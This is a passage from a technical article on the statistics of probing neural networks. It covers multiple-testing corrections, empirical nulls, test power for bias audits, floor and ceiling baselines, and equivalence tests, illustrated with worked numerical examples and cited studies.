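where q is the false discovery rate she will accept. She then declares the k lowest p-values significant. With 240 tests and q = 0.05, a single discovery needs p = 0.0002, as with Bonferroni, but 36 discoveries need only p = 0.0075 for the weakest of them. The more real effects there are, the more lenient the cutoff becomes.

Suppose 40 of the 240 cases are real and have z-scores that average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 200 follow the null. If all the tests are independent, the three rules give these results on average:

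| Rule | Approximate z cutoff | Real effects found, of 40 | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.0 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 2.4 | 34 | 1.5 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.5 | 20 | 0.04 |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds far more of the real effects than Bonferroni, but with 1.5 false positives in a list of about 36. It also needs fewer null draws when there are many discoveries. Here, 133 draws would be enough to reach p = 0.0075, while Bonferroni needs 4,799 to reach its stricter cutoff.

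This suits a claim about the list as a whole, such as "these 36 combinations are mostly real", but not a claim about one item, such as "layer 17 represents honesty". In the example, strong results bring the list's average error rate down to about 4%, but a result right at the cutoff has a 31% chance of being false. Errors may also be concentrated among a few interesting items picked from the list.

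Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, found this problem in published research. They examined about 27,000 test results from psychology and neuroscience using q-values. A result's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would count as a discovery. The q-values appeared severely miscalibrated when read as the probability that an individual finding was false. Because the true status of each finding is unknown, they had to estimate this error from the density of the p-values.

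The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, which neighbouring layers plausibly have. But correlation makes false discoveries cluster. If chance makes an unencoded concept look readable, it may do so in 20 layers at once. The share of discoveries that are false can therefore average 5% across studies even though most studies have almost no false discoveries and a few have many.

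Researchers can use different corrections at different levels. Gröger and colleagues used the maximum-statistic method for the layers within each pair of models, then the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the 204 pairs. A probing study could similarly test each concept once, using the score from its best layer, and then control the false discovery rate across concepts.

### Two meanings of "empirical null"

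The "empirical null" that the statistician Bradley Efron described in 2004 comes from the real tests rather than from null models. His method fits a normal distribution to the central bulk of the z-scores from a large number of tests, assuming that most of the tests have no real effect. The mean and standard deviation of that fit replace the theoretical values of 0 and 1.

If the bulk of the z-scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, for example, a Bonferroni cutoff of 3.5 becomes 4.6. Efron's method can reveal errors that the null models miss because it estimates the spread from the real tests. If a researcher shuffles token labels separately when whole sentences share a label, her null standard deviations will be too small and her z-scores too widely spread, even for concepts that the network doesn't encode.

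The assumption that most tests involve no real effect is often wrong for probes. If eight of the ten concepts can be read at most layers of a language model, most of the 240 z-scores reflect real effects. A null fitted to the bulk of those scores might be centred on a z-score of 6, which would make ordinary successful probes look like noise. The method is more plausible for a search over tens of thousands of sparse-autoencoder features, since most of them probably have nothing to do with any given concept.

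## What does it mean when a probe fails the test?

A probe can fail a significance test for three reasons. The activations may hold no information about the property, the researcher may have too little data to detect it, or a probe may predict the property just as well from the untrained model's activations. Knowing which null the probe failed to beat narrows down the reason.

| Test result | Likely explanations |
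|---|---|
| Does not beat shuffled labels | The probe can't read the property from these activations, or there is too little data |
| Beats shuffled labels but not random weights | The property was just as readable before training, or training helped by less than the test can detect |

Inherited information can't explain the result in the first row. If it had survived training in a readable form, the labels would be related to the activations, and a shuffled-label test with enough data would detect that relationship. BERT's sentiment result fits the second row, because the probes beat guessing but not the random copies.

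*Excess Separability* points out that a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen point in the network. Even with plenty of data, it is usually too strong to conclude that the activations there contain no information about the property. In the earlier example of "not" and "bad", two activations together determine whether a review is negative, but if all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on them has an AUC of 0.5.

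The result also applies only to the labels tested. Hai and Li randomly labelled sentences that mention no demographic group, and none of their 72 tests was significant. But when they applied a probe trained on sentences about men and women to the neutral sentences about 16 occupations, it separated male-dominated from female-dominated jobs with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87.

### How much a test can detect

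The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is three percentage points above chance. With the invented shuffled-label null, which has a standard deviation of 0.020, the probe has to score above 0.533 to pass at the 0.05 level, and it will do so only about 44% of the time. With 100 sentences instead of 1,000, the standard deviation would be about 0.063 and the power about 12%, so we could conclude almost nothing about the network from a failed test.

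Hai and Li worked out how the test's power depends on the text. They imagine an auditor who probes one language model for gender. The AUC is 1.0 when every sentence mentions a man or a woman, 0.70 when about three in ten do, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions. The last result is not significant, even though all three come from the same model.

Their theory uses three quantities. The share of sentences that carry information about the label is α. The separation s is the distance between the average activations of the two classes, measured in standard deviations within a class. The number of test sentences is n. Sentences without a marker such as "man" or "woman" are assumed to lie halfway between the classes. The highest AUC that any linear probe can reach is then:

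$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. AUC compares one sentence from each class, and the three terms cover the cases where both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does, in which case the probe performs at chance.

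When α and s are small, this AUC exceeds 0.5 by about αs/(2√π). To detect the excess with the desired power, it has to be at least z_error + z_power null standard deviations, each of which is about 1/√(3n). Solving for α gives the smallest share the test can detect:

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{\text{error}} + z_{\text{power}})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

For a 5% false positive rate, z_error is 1.645. For 80% power, z_power is 0.842, and for 50% power it is 0.

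Suppose the classes are one standard deviation apart and the researcher has 1,000 test sentences. The test has 80% power only if at least 16% of the sentences carry information about the label (2.05 × 2.487/√1,000 ≈ 0.16). If only 10% do, the power is about 45%, and she would need about 2,600 sentences to raise it to 80%.

This formula doesn't apply to the six language models that Hai and Li tested, because their separations were between 8.3 and 39.8. At that distance the two classes hardly overlap, so moving them further apart doesn't lower the threshold, which becomes (z_error + z_power)/√(3n). With 300 sentences, this is 5.5% for 50% power, whereas the first formula would give 2.3% for a separation of 8.3. The two formulas agree at a separation of about 3.5, so the first is suitable only below that. Both assume a fixed probe scored on new sentences. Hai and Li's cross-validated test needs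 a null 1.4 times as wide, which raises the 5.5% to 7.7%.

The theory predicted the models' AUCs fairly well. Hai and Li measured the separation using only sentences with markers, then predicted the AUC for nine shares of sentences with markers, without fitting anything to those results. They averaged the prediction error for each of 24 combinations of a model and a demographic category. The median of these averages was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. When 30% of 300 sentences had markers, the predicted AUC was about 0.755 and the measured ones were between 0.67 and 0.73. Measured AUCs are expected to be lower because the formula describes the best possible probe, and a real one learns from limited data.

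The evidence for the threshold itself is rougher. In the language models, detection became common above the predicted threshold and fell towards the false positive rate below it. But each detection rate came from only eight runs, so the rates could only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. On artificial data with a known separation, the share needed for 50% power was 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share. A researcher planning a study should therefore treat the threshold as a minimum. If the same factor applied to the example above, she would need markers in 32% to 40% of the sentences instead of 16%.

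More flexible probes made detection less likely. In 72 tests with 300 sentences each, the linear probe detected the demographic category 69 times, a small neural network 53 times and a support vector machine with curved boundaries 46 times. Hai and Li recommend choosing the smallest effect of interest before probing and working out how much data is needed to detect it. If the study has less data than that, they advise reporting a failed test as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

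### Why strict nulls cost power

A random-weight null is harder to beat when random networks already score highly. Suppose training the network halves the probe's errors. If random networks average 60%, accuracy rises by 20 points, but if they average 97%, it rises by only 1.5. Sampling error also shrinks near 100%, from 1.5 points to 0.5 for 1,000 independent predictions, but the gain shrinks much more. Mislabelled test items leave even less room for improvement, because a probe that identifies the property correctly is marked wrong on them.

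Variation between random networks also increases the gain a trained network needs to pass. In the invented example, the random networks' standard deviation is 0.012, so the required gain is about 2.0 points at the 0.05 level. If the standard deviation were 0.024, the required gain would be 3.9 points. Running more random networks wouldn't reduce this spread, and a larger test set would reduce only the part caused by the limited number of sentences.

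Uncertainty in an estimated baseline can also make a result lose significance. *Excess Separability*, the paper on leaked test questions, corrects the probe's accuracy at each layer for surface differences between the suspect questions and a reference set. A permutation test that held this correction fixed gave a p-value of 0.0075. But across random splits of the data, the correction had a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, so the study's only significant result was no longer significant.

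The same probe also found nothing in models that had deliberately been trained on the test questions. In simulations, the method had 80% power when accuracy rose by one or two points between the embeddings and the best layer, but the simulations left out the extra variation, so the real power was lower. The leaked questions may have left only a weak trace, or none that a linear probe can read. The failed test can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and it doesn't show that the models had never seen the questions.

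### Floors and ceilings

Garg proposes reporting how much room a probe had to improve on a simple baseline. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs can give, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input can give. The difference is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

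However good the network's representation is, a probe may fail to beat a baseline that uses only simple inputs if the baseline's score is already close to the best possible score. This happens when the simple inputs already determine the answer, or when even the full input reveals little about it.

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to estimate how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't include. The probe's target was the total weight of the studies, and the floor used only each study's stated sampling variance.

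When Garg switched to data dominated by sampling noise, the largest transformer's probe score fell from an R² of 0.64 to 0.40, and its prediction error rose at least twelvefold. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the switch and 82% after it, so the score fell because the new data contained less information about the target, not because the representation failed.

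For published probes on language models, Garg estimated the floor with classifiers or regressions trained on short sequences of letters or words from the input:

| Target of the published probe | Floor from text alone | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36, for two model sizes |
| Age, gender, education and social status of a user (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
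| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 |

We can't distinguish the New York probes from a regression on borough names and street numbers. But for the world and the United States, the coordinate probes recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom. The truth probe recovered 94%, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish translations.

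The user-attribute probes all fell within the floor's margin of error. The conversations had been written to reveal the attributes, so a probe could add almost nothing to what the text already showed. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes. I am more confident in that conclusion than in the exact percentages for language models, because Garg could not measure most of their ceilings and set them to 1. If the true ceilings are below 1, the probes recovered more of the headroom than Garg reports.

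### Is inherited information still represented?

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a probe does no better on a trained network than on random ones. One view is that only the gain over random weights is evidence about training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that comparing a probe with guessing mixes up structure that the model computed with structure that was already in the input. It calls the gain over the random networks "the quantity of interest". If passing information along were enough to count as representing it, every network, and even a text file, would represent nearly everything in its input.

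Information theory makes this argument more precise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. As Garg notes, Pimentel and colleagues also point out that no representation can carry more information about a label than its input does. Training can therefore only preserve information about the input's properties, discard it or make it easier to read. A comparison with random weights measures how much easier training makes that information for a given probe to read.

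The opposing view is that inherited information still counts. The definition above doesn't depend on where it came from or on what a random network would have contained. Even *The Dead Salmons* accepts that a BERT layer can fail the paper's test and still carry the information.

The best argument for this view is that a later layer receives the activations themselves, not the difference between them and a random network's activations. If a linear probe can read sentiment from them, the next layer can pick out the same direction with its own weights. Equal probe accuracy on trained and random networks also doesn't show that training did nothing. Zhang and Bowman's trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words than untrained ones did, so training may have discarded some properties while preserving the one that remains equally readable.

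Both views are right, but about different claims. A tie between BERT and a random network doesn't support the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, but it is consistent with the claim that sentiment information is available in BERT's activations. Neither claim implies that BERT uses this information. The same signal is available to the next layer of a random network, but only training could have given that layer weights that exploit it. Testing whether BERT uses the information requires an intervention like Jalal-Kamali's.

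### Showing that a difference is negligible

A high p-value doesn't establish that a trained network and its null model are equivalent, because a small, noisy study tends to produce high p-values even when there is a real difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference she would care about. Her null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and she can claim equivalence only if the data reject it. She checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level.

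Suppose a researcher's probe scores 0.51 on the 1,000 invented sentences, where the standard deviation is 0.020. The p-value against shuffled labels is about 0.31, and the 90% interval for the probe's advantage runs from −2.3 to 4.3 points. She can rule out an advantage of five points, the minimum effect that Li and Kim required, but not an advantage of three points. If the true advantage is zero, she would need about 6,200 sentences for an 80% chance of ruling out an advantage of two points.

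Showing that trained networks are equivalent to random ones also requires several trained networks, because the claim is about what training usually does. Suppose probe accuracy averages 0.605 across trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.024, and 0.600 across 100 random networks, with a standard deviation of 0.012. With three trained networks, the 90% interval for the gain runs from −3.5 to 4.5 points, which is too wide to be useful. With ten, it runs from −0.9 to 1.9 points, just inside a two-point margin. These intervals cover variation between networks on the same sentences, so a claim about other sentences would need a wider interval.
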